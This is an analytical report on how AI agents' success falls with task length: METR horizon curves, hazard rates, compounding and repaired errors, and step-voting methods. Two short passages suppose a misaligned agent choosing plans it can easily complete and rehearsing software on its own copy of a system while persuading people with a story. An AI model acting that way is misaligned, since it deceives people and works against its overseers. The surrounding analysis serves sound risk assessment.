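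If the hazard rate rises during a task, two attempts of two hours each are less likely to include a failure than one attempt of four hours, because the agent never reaches the riskier third and fourth hours. If the rate falls, the single long attempt is less likely to fail, because the agent goes through the risky beginning only once.

For a Weibull hazard within tasks, Zhao shows that the probability of two successes, M(t), is

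M(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

When task length is plotted so that each unit is a doubling, the curve for two attempts both succeeding is the single-attempt curve shifted left by 1/k units. The hazard is constant if the shift is one unit, rising if it is smaller, and falling if it is larger. For an agent that succeeds half the time at four-hour tasks, two attempts would both succeed half the time at two hours if k is 1, at 2.8 hours if k is 2, and at one hour if k is 0.5. The direction of this relationship between shift and hazard doesn't depend on the Weibull form. Zhao proves that if the average hazard rate since the start of a task never increases, the shift is at least one unit at every length.

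Zhao applied this to METR's two public releases of data on individual attempts, one with 170 tasks and the other with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests. Attempts launched together may fail together, for instance because a server they share breaks down, and this would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also made estimates using only pairs of attempts from different batches, with a new batch beginning after any gap of at least an hour between start times. The table shows these estimates of 1/k, with 95 percent intervals, for models with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes. A dash means that the release did not include the model, the model's horizon there was below 100 minutes, or there were too few suitable pairs.

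| Model | 1/k, original suite | 1/k, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

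All five intervals from the original suite lie below one, as do three of the five from the larger suite. Across all the models and variations that Zhao counts as formal evidence, no interval lies entirely above one. The repeated attempts therefore provide no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, and for several leading models they suggest that it rises. A separate analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also suggests a rising hazard. The task length at which four attempts had a 50% chance of all succeeding was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

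The evidence for a rise depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. METR's curve has to describe success across tasks correctly. For any given task, attempts in different batches have to be independent, and METR must not have chosen which tasks to rerun based on the results. The spread of difficulty also has to be the same for short and long tasks, whereas Nguyen and Fithian's model lets it vary with length.

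The result for the larger suite also depends on where the task lengths came from. Nine of the ten leading models had intervals below one when Zhao used all pairs of attempts, but none did when he kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The median 1/k across all models, not just the leading ones, was 0.66 for the full suite, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for tasks with estimated lengths. Each kind of task has a higher median on its own than the full suite does, so combining them may account for some of the apparent rise in risk, although the sets of models differ somewhat. Random errors in the human times probably have the opposite effect and hide a rise.

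Interpreting k as a change in risk during a task also requires the prefix assumption that a short task behaves like the start of a longer one. Without it, a k above 1 means only that tasks get harder for the agent faster than they get longer for people. An eight-hour task might be more than eight times as hard as a one-hour task because it requires a coherent design, and the agent might face that difficulty from the first minute. Zhao considers both interpretations consistent with the data.

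Taken literally, the estimate for o3 on the original suite would mean that its hazard rate roughly triples whenever it gets twice as far into a task. A rise that steep seems unlikely, and the method can show a rise where none exists. Suppose, as in Oliver Sourbut's account, that an agent fails whenever a task contains something it cannot do, and that each hour of work has a 50 percent chance of containing such an obstacle. The agent then always succeeds at half of the one-hour tasks and always fails at the other half. Two attempts at the same task both succeed as often as a single attempt does, so the shift is zero, which Zhao's formula treats as an extreme rise. Yet every added hour brings the same 50 percent risk. The example breaks the assumption about the spread of difficulty, because the share of impossible tasks grows with task length. If real tasks are partly like this, the low values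 of 1/k reflect fixed gaps in what an agent can do, and its risk per hour could still be constant.

### Why people's success falls more slowly

The human κ of 0.37 is the main evidence that the risk of failure changes differently for people than for AI agents. A Weibull curve with this κ and a horizon of an hour and a half gives 22 percent success at 12 hours, close to the measured rate Ord noticed. Ord and Hamilton both considered that people may be better at correcting their mistakes.

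Ord's other explanation, that the people attempting the tasks differ in ability, fits these numbers equally well. Suppose half the attempts come from people with a half-life of 27 minutes and half from people with a half-life of ten hours. Together they would succeed 50 percent of the time at an hour and a half and 22 percent of the time at 12 hours, even though each person's hazard rate is constant. As Ord notes, the AI curves don't mix abilities in this way, because each describes a single model. Part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 may come from comparing a group of people with single models. A fairer comparison would pool the attempts of several AI models of different strength and fit one curve to them.

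People also often stopped for reasons that have little to do with how long a task is. METR's contractors had a time horizon of an hour and a half, even though they were paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this horizon artificially low. Contractors earned bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others, so they could often earn more by guessing or giving up early and moving on to a task with better prospects. Others lacked the necessary expertise, or perhaps got bored or interrupted. Of 558 attempts at tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. When people decide early on whether to continue with a task, many failures come near the start and those who carry on expect to finish, so the hazard rate falls without anyone correcting a mistake. AI agents give up too. Half of the 32 failed attempts by o1 that Kwa and colleagues examined ended because it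 abandoned the task or submitted an answer without checking it.

Selection also comes from the way METR sets task lengths. It uses only the times of people who succeeded, so a task has a measured length only if at least one person finished it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically collected about four attempts per task. If people completed very long tasks 5 percent of the time, with four attempts at each, most of these tasks would have no success and therefore no measured length. Among the rest, an average of 27 percent of attempts would succeed. If the human curve leaves out tasks that nobody finished, this selection alone could keep it above 20 percent at 12 hours. The effect is smaller to the extent that the curve includes those tasks at estimated lengths.

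Leaving out failures also shortens the recorded task lengths. If someone gives up after six hours, survival analysis can use the fact that the task would have taken them longer than that. METR chose not to use this method because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The correction would be largest for long tasks, where it is common for most human attempts to fail. People's successes on those tasks would then count as successes at even greater lengths, so the correction wouldn't necessarily bring the human curve closer to an exponential.

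People may still be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, but κ is poor evidence for it. To test this, researchers would have to follow individual people and agents through the same tasks, record when each makes a mistake, and measure how often they recover from it.

### The direction of the hazard rate

The decline in hazard that Hamilton found across tasks accurately describes METR's data. Agents succeed at tasks well beyond their horizons more often than an exponential curve predicts, and both the Weibull curve and METR's curve capture this. We cannot tell from the curve across tasks whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant within a single task. Evidence from repeated attempts favours a rising or constant hazard over a falling one, but choosing between rising and constant depends on assumptions that may well be false.

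To settle this, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao proposes repeatedly running agents on each of several nested versions of a task, where each longer version begins with the entire shorter one. Researchers could also insert an error at a chosen point and see whether the agent recovers, makes further errors because of it, or carries on unaffected. Experiments with simpler chains of steps already do some of this.

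The flatter curve across tasks is the better guide to a plan of unknown difficulty, whatever the curve's cause, if the plan resembles METR's tasks. But it can be badly wrong for a particular plan. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent completes 25 percent of eight-hour tasks overall, but 50 percent of the easy ones and 0.4 percent of the hard ones. An average success rate on long tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often a misaligned agent would succeed if it can tell which plans are easy for it and choose one of those.

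Even if a task's hazard rate is constant, an observer's estimate of it should change as the agent makes progress. An observer who doesn't know at the start whether a task is easy or hard can be 99 percent sure it is easy if the agent is still on course after eight hours. The observer should then expect a risk of failure of about 9 percent in the next hour, compared with 29 percent in the first.

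## Why do agents fail in long chains of steps?

Because METR's data don't show where in a task an agent went wrong, other researchers have built tasks in which they choose the number of steps and score each step. In these experiments, small risks of error add up, and one mistake often leads to others. An agent's progress depends as much on how many of its mistakes it repairs as on how many it makes.

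### Carrying out a plan

An agent can fail a long task because it planned badly or because it made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the second kind of failure with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the word's number and adds that number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57.

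Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models could easily look up numbers and add pairs of numbers when tested on each task separately. Their errors came from having to keep a running total while doing both.

By the subtask formula, a model that gets each step right with probability r completes H steps with probability r^H. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

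H = ln s / ln r

A model with a step accuracy of 90 percent has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of 6.6 steps. Raising its accuracy to 91 percent lengthens that task to only 7.3 steps, but going from 98 to 99 percent lengthens it from 34 steps to 69, and going from 99 to 99.9 percent lengthens it to 693. When step accuracy r is close to 1, this length H is about 0.693/(1 − r). Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because small gains in accuracy on them can mean large gains on long tasks.

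### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, but in these experiments it fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a set share of wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so they tend to follow a history full of errors with another error.

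Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they reasoned afresh at each turn.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add up more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent success, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the error rate was constant, that works out to about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

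Errors also cluster in more realistic work. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), in software engineering tasks an agent's next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. Some of this clustering must come from difficult stretches of a task, where several steps in a row are likely to go wrong anyway. The experiment with altered histories is better evidence that errors cause further errors, because it kept the task the same.

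If a task allows no mistakes, these later errors make no difference, since the first mistake has already ruined the attempt. They matter when an agent could still recover, because an agent that has just made a mistake is less likely to do the next steps correctly.

### Does the risk rise with the number of steps?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine mostly older models on four kinds of artificial task, with 10,664 runs in total. Three kinds involved tracking account balances, following a variable or editing a string of characters. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links for a set number of steps, using a tool to reveal each link. A longer chain begins just like a shorter one, so this comparison comes close to meeting the prefix assumption that METR's data cannot test. These are the success rates for five of the models:

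| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

If the risk of failure per step were constant, the success rate at 16 steps would be the square of the rate at eight. Qwen2.5-72B would then have completed 75 percent of the 16-step chains, but it completed 13 percent. DeepSeek-V3 would have completed 44 percent, but it completed 27 percent. The success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 15 runs, but the drop for Qwen2.5-72B is too large to be chance. Its risk of failure per step seems to have risen as the chain got longer, perhaps because it lost count of the links. Still, in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and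 task, across all four kinds of task, an exponential curve described the decline better than the two alternatives Mittal tried.

Mittal also found that average step accuracy on long tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. This is weaker evidence of a rising hazard rate, because the hazard rate counts only runs that have not yet failed, while average accuracy also includes runs that have. The agents rarely recovered from an error, so average accuracy would fall as more runs went wrong even if the risk of a first error stayed the same.

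Later steps can also be harder than earlier ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a small model 400 records in a row and asked it to flag any that had appeared before. Its error rate on this part of the task rose from about 0.2 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second. But it didn't get worse at recognising records from five or 40 steps earlier. The extra errors came from records that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could occur only late in the run, and from new records that it wrongly flagged as repeats.

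The risk of an error can also appear to fall as a task goes on. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields and then reverse each edit, which should restore the original. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had damaged an average of 25 percent of the content. Rare, large errors caused about 80 percent of the damage. GPT 5.4 made its first large error within two edits in 14 percent of runs. In runs with no large error after 14 edits, the risk of one was about 5 percent for every two further edits. The model handled every edit in a new session, so it couldn't have improved with practice. More likely, the runs still free of large errors were increasingly those whose documents and edits were easy for the model. Zhao warned about this effect in METR's data.

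### Step count or length of text?

The more steps an agent takes, the more text it has to read, and either the steps or the text could cause the decline in success. Mittal tried to separate the two on the three simpler kinds of task. In the ordinary version, the agent received one instruction per turn and saw the whole history, and each doubling of the number of steps multiplied its odds of success by 0.64. When it saw only recent history and a record of the current state, its odds fell faster, by a factor of 0.50 per doubling. When it received all the instructions in a single turn, the factor was 0.67, not significantly different from the ordinary version.

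Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps, not the length of the text. But shortening the history may also have removed information the agent needed, so the result may show only that the agent does worse without that information. Shortening the history helped considerably in the running-total task, where the model needs only the latest total and a shorter history contains fewer of its old mistakes. Serval found that the amount of text can do harm too. The small model also had to number the records, and it made no numbering errors in 20 runs of 400 steps. When Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs.

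### Longer tasks of different kinds

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on a more realistic set of 396 tasks, with 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3 percent on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes to 52.1 percent on tasks that would take two hours or more. The three strongest models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still succeeded about 80 percent of the time on the longest tasks.

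The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. A score that gives credit for partly completed tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task of the same length. An agent that can read a long file at once has fewer chances to make a mistake than you would expect from the time a person needs.

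Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than it would if the risk per step were constant. For Qwen3 30B, they assume long tasks are about four times as long as short ones and predict 33 percent success, but the model achieved 22. However, their short tasks take people at most five minutes and their long ones at least 30, a ratio of at least six. With a ratio of six, the prediction would be 19 percent, slightly below the model's actual result. Average success also rose from 50.5 percent in the third group of tasks to 52.1 percent in the longest, which is hard to explain unless the groups differ in more than length.

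One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1 percent of its runs on short tasks and 25 percent on the longest. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents persist in their errors. It could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start, since few errors can build up before the first part is finished.

The newest models are much stronger, but they still fail many long tasks. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of 77 long command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 37 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32. On the software reconstruction tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 37 steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed 67. A model that takes fewer steps can therefore do better even if its risk of failure at each step is unchanged.

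The software around the model also matters. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which each event has to set off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as much on chains of 13 events as on short chains. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents. This may be because such software lets a model run its code and fix what doesn't work.

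### How repairing mistakes changes the curve

Suppose the agent makes a mistake at each step with probability 1 − r, and catches and repairs a fraction c of its mistakes before they do any harm. The chance that a step causes the task to fail is then (1 − r)(1 − c), so the chance of completing n steps is

S(n) = (1 − (1 − r)(1 − c))^n

and the number of steps at 50 percent success is approximately

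H = 0.693 / ((1 − r)(1 − c))

Repairing mistakes therefore makes the chain 1/(1 − c) times as long. These are the results for an agent with a step accuracy of 99 percent:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Steps at 50 percent success | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 138 | 8% |
| 90% | 693 | 61% |
| 99% | 6,931 | 95% |

The curve stays exponential as long as c is constant. If c falls from 90 to 80 percent during a task, for example because old mistakes are hard to find in a long record, the hazard rate doubles even though the agent makes mistakes no more often than before.

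*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides estimates of c. Two language models labeled errors in 1,259 runs in which agents operated computers or websites, and researchers then checked the labels. This process identified 1,403 errors. Agents repaired 54.8 percent of their errors in computer tasks and 32.8 percent in web tasks. Half of the repairs in computer tasks took at most two steps, but the slowest took 78.

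In the computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6 percent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9 percent. At the same error rate, this improvement would make the chain 1.6 times as long. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, later corrected only about 19 percent of its wrong steps in tests with tools.

Repairing only some errors seems to help little. In the runs with errors that Duan and colleagues examined, agents completed 60.0 percent of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0 percent when they repaired some, and 20.6 percent when they repaired none. This fits the formula's assumption that one unrepaired mistake usually causes failure, though a fifth of the runs without repairs still succeeded. Easy tasks may also produce errors that are easy to repair, so the gap probably overstates how much repair helps.

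After recovering from an error, agents repaired 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type in the same run, and 47.5 percent of those of a different type. They may have learned from the first repair. But the types of error they had already repaired are also likely to be easier to repair, which would produce the same pattern.

The formula can underestimate success where intermediate mistakes don't matter. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of individual subtasks. If the subtasks were independent, it would complete about 35 percent of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7 percent. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which ignores intermediate results that no later step depends on, and part probably comes from the model's ability to carry on after something goes wrong.

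### Why mistakes go unrepaired

An agent has to notice a mistake to repair it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents that work with business software, found that they recovered from up to 54.8 percent of errors in executing a command, which often produce an error message. They never recovered when they left out part of a task, which nothing in the software's response would reveal.

Agents often notice an error but fail to repair it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In most of them, the record already contained the evidence needed to stop the error. In a third of the runs, the agents detected the problem but never removed its effects. The sample excludes runs in which a repair saved the task, so it provides little evidence about how often repairs work.

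Serval's numbering task shows how one wrong value can persist. When Serval raised one of the model's record numbers by ten, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval instead put the correct number before each new record, the model returned to the right count within two steps every time. The model could count, but without those numbers it had no independent source to check its count against.

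A correction can also undo finished work. In a robot task described in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had put away a laptop and hung headphones on their stand. It then went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headphones off the stand, and ran out of time before hanging them up again. An agent editing a file can usually restore an earlier version, but it may not be able to recall a sent message or repair a broken object.

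### Checking every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that error correction can make very long tasks possible under good conditions. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER made every move correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason before answering.

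For each move, MAKER asks the model several times and accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of every other. Each request contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so the model never has to read a long history of its own answers. MAKER also discards answers that are too long or wrongly formatted, since these are more likely to be wrong. If the model is right with probability r and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

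1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r)^k)

If an agent gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, a single attempt at the whole puzzle, which takes about a million moves, would almost certainly fail, with about a thousand errors. If the agent instead votes on each move and accepts an answer once it leads by three votes, the chance of an error on any one move drops to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the puzzle rises to 99.9 percent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

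Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model chooses the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time at some step, voting until one answer leads by three will select that wrong answer 77 percent of the time. Repeated votes also help less when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues tested for this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting.

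In the running-total task, majority voting improved results only slightly. One likely reason is that every vote was based on the same long history, including its mistakes. Asking models to check their own totals didn't solve the problem either. The checks made some models run out of space for text sooner, and others made new arithmetic errors while checking.

The puzzle also suits voting because the strategy is known, the next step can be worked out from the position of the disks alone, and a program can immediately tell whether two answers are the same. Meyerson and colleagues gave the models the strategy, and they leave open how well their method would work when models also have to find one. Programming shares some of these advantages, since an agent can run its code and test the result. Laban and colleagues tested models in 52 fields, and Python was the only one in which most of the models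 could make 20 edits with almost no damage.

Many steps in other work have no such test. Ten versions of a persuasive message may all differ without any being wrong, and the agent finds out whether one works only after sending it. A misaligned agent could repeatedly test the software it needs on its own copy of a system, but checking in advance whether a particular person would believe its story would be much harder.

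## How far apart are the 50, 80 and 99 percent horizons?

An agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time typically succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. The table shows the 50 and 80 percent horizons for six models. Ord quotes METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first estimates for o3 and GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and METR's March note on modelling assumptions implies an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

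| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | about 2 h 40 min | about 30 min | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

METR has since revised some of these figures (o3's 50 percent horizon is 2 hours 1 minute on the larger suite), so small differences between the ratios mean little.

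Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon was four to six times as long as the 80 percent horizon for models up to o3. The 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80 percent horizon every 204. That ratio is 2 to 2.6 doublings, so the best agents take 14 to 18 months to go from completing a kind of task half the time to completing it 80 percent of the time. With the 89-day doubling time in METR's January figures, the delay is six to eight months, or ten months if the ratio is ten. For one-hour tasks, the delay was about a year at most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed them half the time in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed slightly longer ones 80 percent of the time in February 2026.

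The delay may be longer in ordinary work. According to Naam, the 80 percent horizon for research inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

### The ratio under each curve

With a constant hazard rate, the 50 percent horizon is always 1/log₂(1.25), or 3.1, times as long as the 80 percent horizon. The ratio is larger for all six models in the table.

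The other two curves have a shape parameter that can widen the gap. The Weibull curve, 2^(−(t/h)^κ), equals 0.8 when (t/h)^κ is 0.32, which gives

80 percent horizon = h × 0.32^(1/κ)

The corresponding formula for METR's curve is

80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A fivefold gap therefore corresponds to a κ of 0.70 or a β of 0.86, and a tenfold gap to a κ of 0.49 or a β of 0.60. For any other success rate p, log₂(1/p) replaces 0.32 and 1/p − 1 replaces 1/4. The next table shows how many times shorter each horizon is than the 50 percent horizon, for typical values of κ and β.

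| Required success rate | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 23 | 16 |
| 99% | 69 | 1,160 | 312 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 54,000 | 5,600 |

Recent reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra has a 50 percent horizon of roughly 40 hours, or one work week. An agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent would have an 80 percent horizon of 13 hours with a constant hazard rate, six hours on the Weibull curve and seven hours on METR's. Its 99 percent horizon would be 35 minutes, two minutes and eight minutes, respectively.

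Ord assumed a constant hazard rate to estimate how long agents would take to become highly reliable. If horizons double every seven months, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon does, and each additional nine (99.9 percent, for example) takes another two years. If horizons double every 89 days instead, the lag for 99 percent is about a year and a half with a constant hazard rate, two years on METR's curve and two and a half on the Weibull curve. These estimates extrapolate from curves that nobody has checked at such high success rates.

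### Very short and very long tasks

The same three curves give the following success rates for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50 percent horizon:

| Task length | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| One quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 75% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 25% |
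| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |

Between half the horizon and twice the horizon, all three curves stay within 12 percentage points of one another. The Weibull curve and METR's differ by less than five points from a tenth of the horizon to four times the horizon. METR's data are noisy enough that both curves fit about equally well. At ten times the horizon, however, one predicts more than twice as many successes as the other, and both predict at least 60 times as many as the constant-hazard curve.

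More data on long tasks would settle the question, but separating a 6 percent success rate from a 14 percent one by two standard errors requires about 65 unrelated tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, each task would have to take a person 120 hours, four times as long as the longest task in METR's suite. METR has many tasks at ten times the horizon of weaker models, but those tasks take minutes or hours, and the curve may have a different shape for tasks that take weeks.

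The short end is just as uncertain. Ord reports that the 99 percent horizon on the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as on METR's curve. But if both curves had the same 50 percent horizon and the same 80 percent horizon, one-fifth as long, their 99 percent horizons would differ only by a factor of two. Most of the twentyfold gap must therefore come from a difference in how steeply success falls in the two fits, including at lengths where METR has data.

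### What determines the 80 percent figure

METR calculates the 50 and 80 percent horizons from the same fitted curve, so progress on very long tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and a β of 1, which makes its 80 percent horizon one hour. A new version does better only on tasks that the old one seldom completed. Its fitted curve might have a 50 percent horizon of six hours and a β of 0.7, which would make its 80 percent horizon 50 minutes.

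The near-equal doubling times at 50 and 80 percent are also partly a product of this method. They show that β had no strong trend over the years, which is weaker evidence than the same growth in two separate measurements would be. One of the METR paper's main authors writes in METR's note on the limits of time horizons that the 80 percent figure began as something of an afterthought, to check whether the trend depended on the choice of 50 percent.

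Failures on very easy tasks have a large effect on the fitted curve. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and the penalty for each result is the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. If the curve predicts 99.9 percent success and the agent fails, the penalty is ten times as large as for a failure at 50 percent. A few careless failures on one-minute tasks therefore flatten the curve, which lowers the 80 percent horizon. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

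Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curve for METR's March note. For Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of two. Estimates for other models generally varied less, because Opus 4.6 was closest to the end of the task suite.

Barry also tried to correct for errors in the recorded task lengths. The method, called SIMEX, adds further random errors to the lengths, observes how the horizons change, and extrapolates backwards to lengths without errors. These are the results for Opus 4.6 with four of the curves, with the uncorrected horizons worked out from Barry's percentages:

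| Curve | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio | Ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 | 6.0 |
| METR's curve, capped at 99.5 percent success | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| METR's curve, same slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Weibull curve | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 9.9 | 5.5 |

After the correction, every ratio lies between five and six, close to those of earlier models. So errors in the task lengths and the way METR fits the curve probably account for much of the unusually wide gap for Opus 4.6. The curve with a common slope, which gives every model the same ratio, also best predicted results on unseen task families. But the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 sometimes didn't change and sometimes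 more than doubled.

A few tasks can also move both horizons. About 15 percent of METR's suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench problems in machine-learning research. Without the public tasks, the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon falls from about 70 minutes to about 50. Removing the RE-Bench problems causes most of the fall at 50 percent. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench.

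The 80 percent horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 also all lie between two and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length. Success rates should therefore barely change there either. An agent that succeeds slightly less than 80 percent of the time throughout the range would have an 80 percent horizon of about two minutes, while one that succeeds slightly more than 80 percent of the time would have a horizon of about 30 minutes. METR's curve does not show this sensitivity because it assumes that success declines steadily as tasks get longer.

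### A typical task and the average over tasks

Even with perfect data, "80 percent success at one hour" could mean that an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on a one-hour task of typical difficulty, or that it succeeds on 80 percent of attempts at one-hour tasks chosen at random. Moss calls the first the typical horizon and the second the marginal horizon.

Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of success, or odds of four to one, on the typical one-hour task. Half of all one-hour tasks are like this. For a quarter of them the odds are 16 times better, and for the other quarter they are 16 times worse. The agent then succeeds on 98 percent of the easy tasks and 20 percent of the hard ones, and its average across all one-hour tasks is 70 percent. The hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy tasks raise it, because an 80 percent chance can rise by at most 20 points. If the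 agent's chance on the typical task were 50 percent, the two effects would cancel out. The two definitions therefore give the same 50 percent horizon but different 80 percent horizons.

In Moss's model, which gives each task its own difficulty, the typical and marginal 80 percent horizons are far apart. They are 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 110 minutes and five minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Moss first concluded that METR had calculated the typical horizon and so overstated what models can do at 80 percent success by roughly a factor of ten.

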